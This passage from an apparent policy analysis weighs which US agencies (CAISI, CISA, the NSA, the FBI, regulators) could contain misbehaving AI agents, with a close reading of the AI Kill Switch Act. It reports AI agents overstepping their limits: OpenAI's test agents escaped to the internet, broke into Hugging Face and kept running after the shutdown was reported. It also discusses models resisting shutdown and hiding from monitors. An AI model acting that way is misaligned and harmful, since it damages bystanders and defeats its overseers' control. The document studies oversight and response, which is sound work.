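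CISA's remaining AI expertise is harder to measure, because the agency does not seem to have published a count of its AI specialists. In 2024 it had an AI planning group within the JCDC. It has since helped write the guidance of May and October 2026, and it belongs to the working group choosing a secret benchmark for frontier models, so it must still employ some people who understand AI agents. But none of this work requires the ability to rerun a failed test or interpret a model's reasoning, and CISA has no known agreement with developers for access to unreleased models.

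CISA's hiring plans do not obviously fill that gap. Acting director Nick Andersen told reporters in September that the agency was prioritizing its operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, along with its regional staff. He also called AI a gamechanger, but his concern was the number of software flaws that infrastructure operators would have to handle. In a strategy published in October, CISA promised a sharper focus on threats to critical infrastructure and a yearlong review of its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The review would be a good time to decide whether CISA needs its own model investigators or a firm arrangement to borrow them from CAISI.

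### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give CISA a much larger role. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters had other emergencies in mind.

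The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. CISA's director would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses and the risks to national security.

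Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider, too, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

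**What counts as an incident.** A "covered incident" is any of four kinds of event that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.) The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario".

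That last term is much broader than loss of control as Gruetzemacher uses the phrase. It applies whenever a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission, disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, which is an advantage over California's SB 53, under which loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. But read literally, it could include an office agent that misunderstands its task and reorganises the wrong files.

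The bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. SB 53 sets the same general deadline, which is far too long when an agent is still running. The Department of Homeland Security would need information within hours to use the bill's emergency power, so it would usually have to learn of an incident from the victim, the press or a voluntary call. A short first notice, followed by the full report, would fit the rest of the bill better.

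The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, could issue an emergency order requiring a company to take any of the listed steps, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. A credible warning would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

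After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, and could subpoena documents and testimony. These clauses would fill the largest gap in CISA's present powers by entitling it to see evidence that only the developer has.

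**Appeals and penalties.** The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. After notice and a chance for a hearing, violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology. Even the smaller maximum penalty would exceed that, though it would be a minor expense for the largest developers.

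The bill doesn't specify when a shutdown order ends, what a company must prove before it switches a model back on, or who judges the proof. A shutdown law ought to cover restarts, because OpenAI's worst decision before the break-in was to resume testing on 7 July. The law could require CISA to obtain an assessment from CAISI before lifting an order.

### Applying the bill to Hugging Face

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not have covered the break-in. The break-in began inside a structured test, and OpenAI had never offered one of the models involved to anyone outside the company.

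The second reason is the weaker of the two. OpenAI sells other systems and would easily pass the revenue test. The bill defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing that went into it, and the requirement to offer it to others is in the definition of a covered company. The more sensible reading is that a company qualifies through its main products and then has duties for all its expensive models. The definition can also be read as applying to each model separately, which would exempt the research model. But that would also exempt every newly released model, since none of them earned $500 million in the previous year, and Congress is unlikely to want a shutdown law that leaves out the newest models. The drafters should make the first reading explicit.

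The testing exclusion is more difficult. It has a good purpose, because developers run many tests that try to provoke deception or resistance to shutdown. If each success counted as a federal incident, CISA would receive more reports than it could handle, and companies might test less. But OpenAI could have used the same exclusion to argue that its agents were still taking a hacking test when they entered Hugging Face's servers.

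The natural reply is that a model that has escaped is no longer being tested. The text partly supports this, because it defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI's agents had been outside any such environment since 8 July, when they reached the internet. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and nobody was controlling what happened on its machines. Anthropic's incidents are even clearer examples, because the internet connection was open from the start and the environment was never properly controlled.

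OpenAI's lawyers could point out that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. They could add that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, solving the test problems, and merely chose an unauthorised way to do it. A court might well reject both arguments, but an official who must quickly decide whether to order a shutdown should not have to predict what a court will do. A sentence added to the bill could end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside its test environment.

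With that sentence in place, the bill would still have helped more with the end of the incident than with the beginning.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the amended bill would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Security alert during a test | No order, because the exclusion still applies |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that something has taken over a service inside the test environment | Probably no order, for the same reason |
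| 8 to 13 July | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | An order in principle, but nobody knows that OpenAI is the company to receive it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | An order at once if OpenAI calls; otherwise a report by 4 August |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI reports a full shutdown, then finds another version in use | An inspection to check that everything has stopped |

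Federal power would have been most useful in the case shown in the last row. Inspectors with a right to see OpenAI's systems might have found the remaining version sooner if CISA had people who knew where to look, but the bill itself contains no money to hire them.

### Supporters, objections and prospects

AI safety groups welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. In July, OpenAI took several days to find and stop everything that was running, which supports Steinhauser's argument.

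Neither Roll Call nor Broadband Breakfast quotes an opponent, but there are serious objections. One is that a shutdown can harm people who depend on the model. The Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. An emergency order aimed at a few accounts could have similarly wide effects. CISA would have to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, but the clause on emergency orders requires them to be proportionate only to the incident. It should also require the secretary to consider the damage an order would do.

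The bill also carries a risk of political misuse, because it would let a cabinet member shut down a company's main product before any court had looked at the evidence. The White House has clashed with CISA over claims that the agency helped suppress conservative views, and an agency under that kind of pressure may find it hard to oppose an order that the evidence doesn't support, or to press for one that it does. The compulsory report to Congress is a useful check, but the public would see less because the bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws.

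CISA could lose some goodwill if it gained new powers, as could CAISI. Victims such as Hugging Face would have little to fear from the bill, but a developer might hesitate to call CISA informally about a strange test result. The bill reduces this risk slightly by making voluntary disclosure a factor in setting the ordinary penalties.

CISA also might not be ready in time. The bill allows 90 days to write rules on which companies are covered and what they must be able to shut down. CISA's main rule under CIRCIA, which became law in March 2022, was still unfinished more than four and a half years later. The AI rules should be easier to write because they would apply to far fewer companies, but CISA would be writing them with a depleted staff and little experience in the field.

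In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so he will help set the agenda when they take control of the House in January. His bill will compete with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill with its own emergency power. Any version would also have to pass the Senate and win over a president whose administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements with the companies.

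## When would defence, intelligence or law enforcement agencies be the right lead?

The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the FBI have round-the-clock staff, long experience with intruders, and reach outside the United States, which CAISI and CISA are short of. One of them could be the right lead if a foreign state may have hijacked an AI system, if an agent is running on servers abroad that no American court can reach, or if the misbehaving system belongs to the military. They are a poor choice for an accident at an American AI company, because federal law keeps the armed forces out of most domestic policing and the FBI's main hacking statute covers people who meant to break in.

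### Skills built for foreign networks

The NSA and Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, are both part of the Defense Department and are headed by the same officer. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Joshua Rudd, then the nominee, discussed four separate roles that come with the job and promised to balance them. Leading the response to AI incidents would give that officer a fifth role.

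Neither the NSA nor Cyber Command would have to build an emergency service from scratch. The NSA runs a 24-hour operations centre and has extensive classified computing. Cyber Command's mission force has roughly 6,000 posts, nearly three times CISA's remaining workforce. Its teams already travel to allied countries, when invited, to hunt for intruders on government networks. Such a team would also be useful to a hospital with a misbehaving AI agent on its servers.

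The NSA also has better access to frontier models than most agencies. In 2023 it opened an AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, largely to protect AI systems from foreign adversaries. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials, under Executive Order 14409. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not disclose whether any developer had provided an unreleased one.

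However, the tests under the executive order measure how well a model can hack. A hacking benchmark would have shown in advance how skilled OpenAI's agents were in July, but not that they were willing to attack a bystander. The NSA may employ people who study why models misbehave, but it has published little on the subject, and AISI has a much clearer record of such work.

The testing programme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agent built on one could be especially hard to stop, because no developer can switch off every copy.

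### Limits on soldiers and spies at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Military personnel may lend equipment to the police and give them technical advice, but generally may not search, seize or arrest. When applying the act, courts have also considered whether the military subjected civilians to compulsory power. The act should not prevent the military from helping a hospital clean its servers. A general's order to OpenAI to halt a test would come close to what the act forbids, although Congress could pass a law permitting such orders.

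The Pentagon's rules on supporting civil authorities are written for cases where another body is in charge. A civilian agency asks for help, and the department considers whether the request is lawful, what it would cost and how it would affect military readiness. If the department agrees, its people stay under military command but work towards the civilian agency's goals. CISA could therefore ask for a Cyber Command team after an AI incident and still lead the response. Britain treats military help to civilian departments in much the same way.

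The split between military law, mostly in Title 10 of the US Code, and intelligence law, mostly in Title 50, is a further complication. Cyber Command can disrupt a foreign computer under military authority if the president or the defense secretary approves. The NSA can collect information from the same computer under intelligence authority, but it generally needs a court order to target anyone in the United States. The two organisations share a headquarters and a chief, so their lawyers must decide which authority applies before either acts.

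An escaped AI agent would be hard to classify as a foreign or domestic matter. Suppose it left a data centre in California, rented a server in Frankfurt and used it to break into a hospital's network in Texas. Part of its route would be foreign, but its owner and victim would both be American. The NSA could avoid most of the problem by lending specialists to the FBI, as a 1981 executive order on intelligence allows.

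Some other national security powers might reach a developer, though Congress wrote none of them for this purpose.

| Power | What it allows | Weakness in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president can put government orders ahead of a company's other work and demand information about an industry | Its purpose is to get things made, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them |
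| Section 706 of the Communications Act | The president can close or take over communications facilities | For wired networks, the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war |
| Supply-chain risk designation | The Pentagon can keep a supplier out of military contracts | The model keeps running for everybody else |

The Defense Production Act is most promising as a way to obtain information. President Biden invoked it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could restore the requirement and extend it to incidents without a new law. Using the act to stop a model would be much harder to justify. When Pentagon officials threatened to invoke it in February 2026, they wanted Anthropic to supply Claude on terms the company had refused, not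 to shut it down.

### The FBI's tools

The FBI doesn't face these limits at home. It has cyber investigators across the country, a 24-hour watch centre, and staff in American embassies who can ask foreign police for help. In April 2021, with a federal judge's permission, it deleted back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned American email servers, without asking the owners first. It could seek similar permission to remove whatever an AI agent had left behind.

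Many victims will call the FBI first, as Hugging Face's decision to turn to law enforcement suggests. On 1 December 2026 the bureau's director, Kash Patel, promoted Countershift, an FBI programme meant partly to get intrusion reports to responders faster, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). A day earlier, CISA had warned that criminals were using AI attack tools to hit more organisations at greater speed, with the same methods as before. These tools could leave traces very similar to those of an agent acting by itself, so the FBI will increasingly have to tell the two apart.

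The FBI is good at the early stage of an intrusion investigation, when nobody knows who the intruder is. It has a weaker claim to lead once investigators trace the intrusion to a developer and find that no person ordered it.

### A break-in that nobody intended

Federal hacking cases rest mainly on the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Under Justice Department rules, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had been inside Hugging Face until a week after the break-in ended.

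Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as it stands for such cases. Kiran Raj, another former senior official there, told the Associated Press he thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that made it (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

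The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July incident would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees because they are people who can intend things, but courts have not extended that rule to software.

**Recklessness.** Some lawyers think the CFAA already covers careless testing. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) relies on a clause about anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. It argues that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. That is a fair description of the test in July. But recklessness is enough only for the damage,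 so a prosecutor would still face the original problem of proving that the access was intentional.

The two precedents they cite are limited because both defendants meant their software to reach the machines it affected, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction. In the other case, a court allowed a civil claim to go ahead against Porsche over a software update that had unintended effects on cars.

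A ruling of 4 August 2026 helps prosecutors a little. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's website for Perplexity's customers. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling might protect a developer whose customer misuses an agent, but it offers OpenAI less protection because the company was both the developer and the user in July.

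The case is still an imperfect guide. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that Perplexity's agent could not operate independently of its user. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, chose their own target. Even if a court held that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's servers through its agents, it would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally.

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it did not know its models might do this. That argument will get stronger with every disclosure, and Meta and Google have already made disclosures of their own. But a company can know that models sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is doing so now. General knowledge of the risk would support a claim of negligence or recklessness better than a charge that requires intent.

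The CFAA would be more useful against a company that discovered a break-in by its own agents and let them continue. Its staff would then know whose computers the agents were in and that nobody had given permission. This gives developers a strong reason to stop their agents as soon as they discover a break-in, but it may also discourage some from monitoring their agents closely.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Bailey doubted that changing the statute would help, since such laws are supposed to apply in the same way to every technology. Britain has a similar gap, because the basic offence in its Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised.

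California has gone further in civil law, where a provision in force since January 2026 bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. In late September a legal nonprofit used it to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI called the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The state's hacking law still requires the nonprofit to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. A civil suit takes months or years, so it can compensate for harm but is little help in containing an agent.

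### Why the missing crime weakens the FBI as lead

Intent affects the response as well as any later trial. To get a search warrant, the FBI must show a judge probable cause to believe that a crime occurred and that the search will find evidence of it. An unexplained break-in easily meets that standard. If OpenAI then shows that its own test agents were responsible, the case for searching OpenAI becomes weaker, just when investigators most need its logs. The FBI would not have to take the company's word, and a grand jury could demand documents on less evidence. But if the response depends on suspicion of a crime, investigators could lose the legal power to continue before anyone has found out why the model misbehaved.

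A warrant also lets agents seize evidence, which is different from keeping a model switched off. In principle, the FBI could seize the machines the model was running on, but in a large data centre those machines may also serve hospitals, banks and other customers.

The bureau's leaders have shown limited interest in accidents. By late September 2026 the FBI had announced no investigation into any of the companies. Tucker reports that Patel told Congress the FBI needed, given its resources, to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche made a broader promise to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Patel's priority is sensible for a police force, but it excludes nearly all of the summer's incidents.

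The risk of prosecution can also make people less willing to talk. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the case to show how blame can fall on the nearest person the law recognises, even if that person had little control. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent to the driver might be the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test. An engineer in that position would be wise to call a lawyer before answering questions, which would delay answers that responders would want within minutes.

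The threat of prosecution does have one good effect, which is to give companies a reason to keep records that would be very useful to anyone investigating an incident. Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, so that the company has a defence.

### Speed, reach and hostile states

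The best reason to involve these agencies early is that an accident can look like an attack. *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in the online national security law journal *Just Security*, lists several real operations. In one, a group linked to China used Claude for espionage with little human input, according to Anthropic. In another, Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack and said it suspected China-linked groups. In the Hugging Face case, the NSA might have been able to check whether a foreign state was involved faster than anyone else.

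If a state had hijacked the agents, the usual arrangements for attacks would apply, and the FBI would lead the investigation. Mixed cases are harder. For example, an agent might escape by accident, and a foreign service might then find and redirect it. The security agencies would have a good claim to lead from that point, because the developer could no longer end the incident by shutting down its own machines.

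National security agencies would have an even stronger claim to lead if the model had been stolen. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo told these agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that power them from foreign adversaries. If a stolen copy of a model ran out of control on servers in a hostile country, no American company could halt it and no American court could order the servers' owner to do so. Cyber Command might be able to disrupt the servers, but the effect could be brief. In 2020 it reportedly disrupted Trickbot, a large network of computers that criminals had hijacked, and the criminals soon began to rebuild it.

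If the server is in a friendly country, asking the local police to unplug it would usually be better than a secret military operation, which could cause a second incident worse than the first.

An agency's reach abroad can also be a disadvantage. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health website around September. Australia is a close intelligence partner of the United States, so a call from the NSA would probably reassure officials there. If agents entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the NSA would be about the worst choice to explain that it was an accident. China would have good reason to suspect spying and might respond before it believed the explanation. The State Department or a civilian technical body would be more credible.

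### Secrecy, trust and the NSA's own interest

Secrecy is the most obvious drawback of an NSA lead. Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing the results of the agency's classified tests with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can decline the testing programme but not the label. The label may do a company little harm, but similar secrecy during an incident could keep other developers from learning about a flaw in their own test environments and keep victims from learning that they were harmed.

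The NSA can work openly when it chooses, as it did when it helped write the October guidance. Britain's NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, shows that an intelligence agency can run a public service if the government sets one up for the purpose. In the US, however, the recent trend has been towards publishing less. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office notes that the reported pause in CAISI's publications came soon after the executive order that gave the NSA its new role.

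Intelligence officers also spend their careers looking for adversaries. That habit is useful against Russian spies, but it could lead them to keep looking for foreign involvement when the cause is a badly designed test. They would probably classify the evidence while they searched, which would prevent most of the AI researchers who could explain it from seeing it.

Companies have reasons to be wary of the NSA too. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about its surveillance embarrassed American technology firms, which had to reassure foreign customers. A developer might not want those customers to hear that NSA staff had been reading its logs. Still, this objection is weaker than it was a few years ago. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their AI available on classified systems. Anthropic works with the NSA despite a legal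 dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax some limits on military use. The companies are evidently willing to sell to the security agencies, but it is less certain that they would report their mistakes to such a large customer.

The NSA's use of AI models creates a conflict of interest. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA is experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to it. If the NSA had to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving model, that model might be one of its own tools. The June memo would add to the pressure to keep it running, because it tells security agencies to get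 the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the opposite conflict could also arise. If the Pentagon had the power to halt a model, a company that had refused its terms might suspect that a shutdown was punishment, even when the danger was real. It would be safer to give these agencies a strong advisory role. H.R. 9917 does something similar by requiring consultation with the intelligence director before an emergency order.

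### When the misbehaving system is the military's own

The summer's incidents came from companies and a British testing institute, but governments are starting to use similar agents against real targets. *Just Security* cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations. It also describes a presidential memorandum that lets private companies, under federal supervision, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not rule out the use of AI agents in these operations.

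A mistake here could be much more serious than the one at Hugging Face. An agent might hit a hospital that shares a network with its target, do more damage than its operators planned, or interfere with another American operation. It might also enter the systems of a foreign military, whose government would not know that the intrusion was an accident and could take it for the start of an attack.

The military has to contain its own AI systems because its operators have the access and the clearances, and a civilian agency might not know that the operation exists. The NSA's director can issue binding directives for national security systems, much as CISA can for civilian agencies. *Just Security* recommends that operators be able to restrict or shut down any AI system used in the new programme, and that the system keep tamper-proof logs.

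The military should lead only on containment. Civilian victims would still need help, and in the United States they should get it from CISA. CISA can pass on technical details without revealing where they came from, so a hospital could learn what to look for on its servers even if the operation remained secret. A victim abroad could get the same warning through its own country's cyber agency. Without a firm rule in favour of warning victims, officials would be tempted to classify the mistake and say nothing.

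Someone outside the chain of command should also investigate what went wrong and decide whether the system is safe to use again. The Pentagon's inspector general has security clearances and can demand documents. But the defense secretary can block the inspector general's inquiries into sensitive operations, and must notify Congress when doing so. Few auditors can interpret a model's reasoning, though cleared specialists from CAISI could help them.

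Congress also needs to hear about such incidents. The Pentagon must already notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, but that duty might not cover an accident during a routine one. *Just Security* proposes that several committees, including those for intelligence and homeland security, receive reports whenever an AI operation in the new programme exceeds its limits, and that the public learn as much as possible.

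After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force usually holds a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak without fear of being punished for what they say. It also holds a separate legal investigation and publishes the report. This is a useful model for failures of AI agents, because it would let engineers explain a failure quickly and still give the public an account, with the secret parts removed.

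## Could regulators lead, industry by industry or for AI as a whole?

Regulators can order a company to stop, which CAISI, CISA and the FBI mostly cannot do. Many of the companies they supervise need a permit to operate, so an order can take effect within days. But each industry regulator has power only over its own industry, and frontier developers mostly fall outside all of them. The European Commission does supervise those developers under the EU's AI Act. It has broad powers but has used them slowly so far.

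### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, where people might be working. Waymo had given two possible causes for similar incidents in the spring. The software may have failed to recognise the zone, which is an ordinary fault, or it may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The second is closer to autonomous misbehaviour, because the car takes a forbidden route in pursuit of a legitimate goal.

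Waymo knew about the problem long before the ban. Its own chronology up to June is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The later dates come from the DMV and press reports on the recalls.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Who acted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Entered closed construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo began a review on 20 April and limited freeway driving |
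| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo limited freeway driving again |
| 8 to 12 June | | Waymo decided on a recall and reported it to NHTSA |
| 25 June | Began returning to freeways | Waymo, which was updating the software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | The DMV imposed its ban on 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA |

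Federal law gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect after deciding that one exists. Waymo took four days for its June recall, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement. But it had taken seven weeks after its first review to decide that there was a defect. The deadline did not shorten that longer stage, and California's reporting law for AI developers has the same limitation.

The DMV was much faster in November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another car tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. Within six days of the first incident, the DMV imposed the ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order did not become public until 17 November.

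Counting from 5 November makes the DMV look somewhat better than it should. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list closed-lane incidents from 1 October. It is unclear when the DMV learned of the earlier ones. Its new reporting rules cover collisions, stranded cars, system failures and some hard braking, so a car that drives smoothly into and out of a closed lane might not appear in any report.

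### Who decides on the restart

The most useful part of the DMV's order is its condition for lifting the ban, which lasts until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In June, by contrast, the federal filing describes Waymo's return to freeways as a decision the company carried out alongside its own software update. Earlier restrictions and corrective actions had evidently not worked, since the DMV told KQED, for its report *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after them.

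Nobody outside OpenAI could ask for such proof before the company resumed testing on 7 July. The DMV can ask Waymo for it without knowing how to repair Waymo's software, although it has to judge whether the proof is any good.

NHTSA's experience suggests how hard that judgement can be. In November 2025 an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped running cars at school pick-up and drop-off times in Austin, Texas, as the local school district had requested. The email, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), mentions 19 incidents in which cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA was investigating whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix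 was in place.

The DMV's authority also ends at the state line. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, but did so voluntarily. The federal recalls, which apply nationwide, came after the ban. One covered the response to police hand signals, for which Waymo had finished a fix 13 days earlier, and the other covered closed freeway lanes, for which it still had no permanent fix.

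### Lessons from Cruise

The DMV could make such a narrow order because it had recently changed its rules. Before April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now limit the number of cars, the roads they use or their hours, or require a human in the car. The DMV appears to have used this power to impose the freeway ban. The ban left Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets, which matters if the company is right that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers.

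In August 2023, the DMV had no such intermediate option when cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. Officials did not want to shut the service down, so they persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later.

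The California DMV suspended Cruise partly because it considered the cars unsafe. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives another reason, that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. The DMV maintained that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. A regulator that depends on a company's evidence can be misled about what it is regulating. The risk is greater with AI developers, because their logs are harder to read than a video.

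Cruise never regained permission to run its cars without a driver. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors needed to show only that the company had lied about the collision, not that anyone had intended it.

Having two state regulators complicated the case. The DMV shared jurisdiction with the California Public Utilities Commission, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August, the commission approved a large expansion of Cruise's service, days before the DMV asked the company to shrink it. If two regulators can conflict over one car company in one city, several could easily conflict over an AI model used across the economy.

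### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An older financial case shows how little a regulator can do while a fast system is running. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital started using new software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. That server ran old code, which kept sending orders to the stock market. The fault was ordinary and involved no AI model choosing its own steps. But the firm made millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

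The SEC found that an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made it worse, as it would have if an official had ordered it.

More than 14 months later, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million SEC penalty. The case rested on a rule, described in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, that requires brokers to have controls in place before they trade. The SEC therefore did not have to prove that anyone meant to send the orders. A similar rule for AI developers would avoid much of the difficulty prosecutors have in proving intent under the hacking laws. It would also give companies a reason to install automatic limits, the only controls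 likely to work within 45 minutes.

### What other industry regulators could do

Several American regulators have emergency powers that could be useful if an AI agent misbehaved inside their industry.

| Industry | What officials could do | Where the power would fall short |
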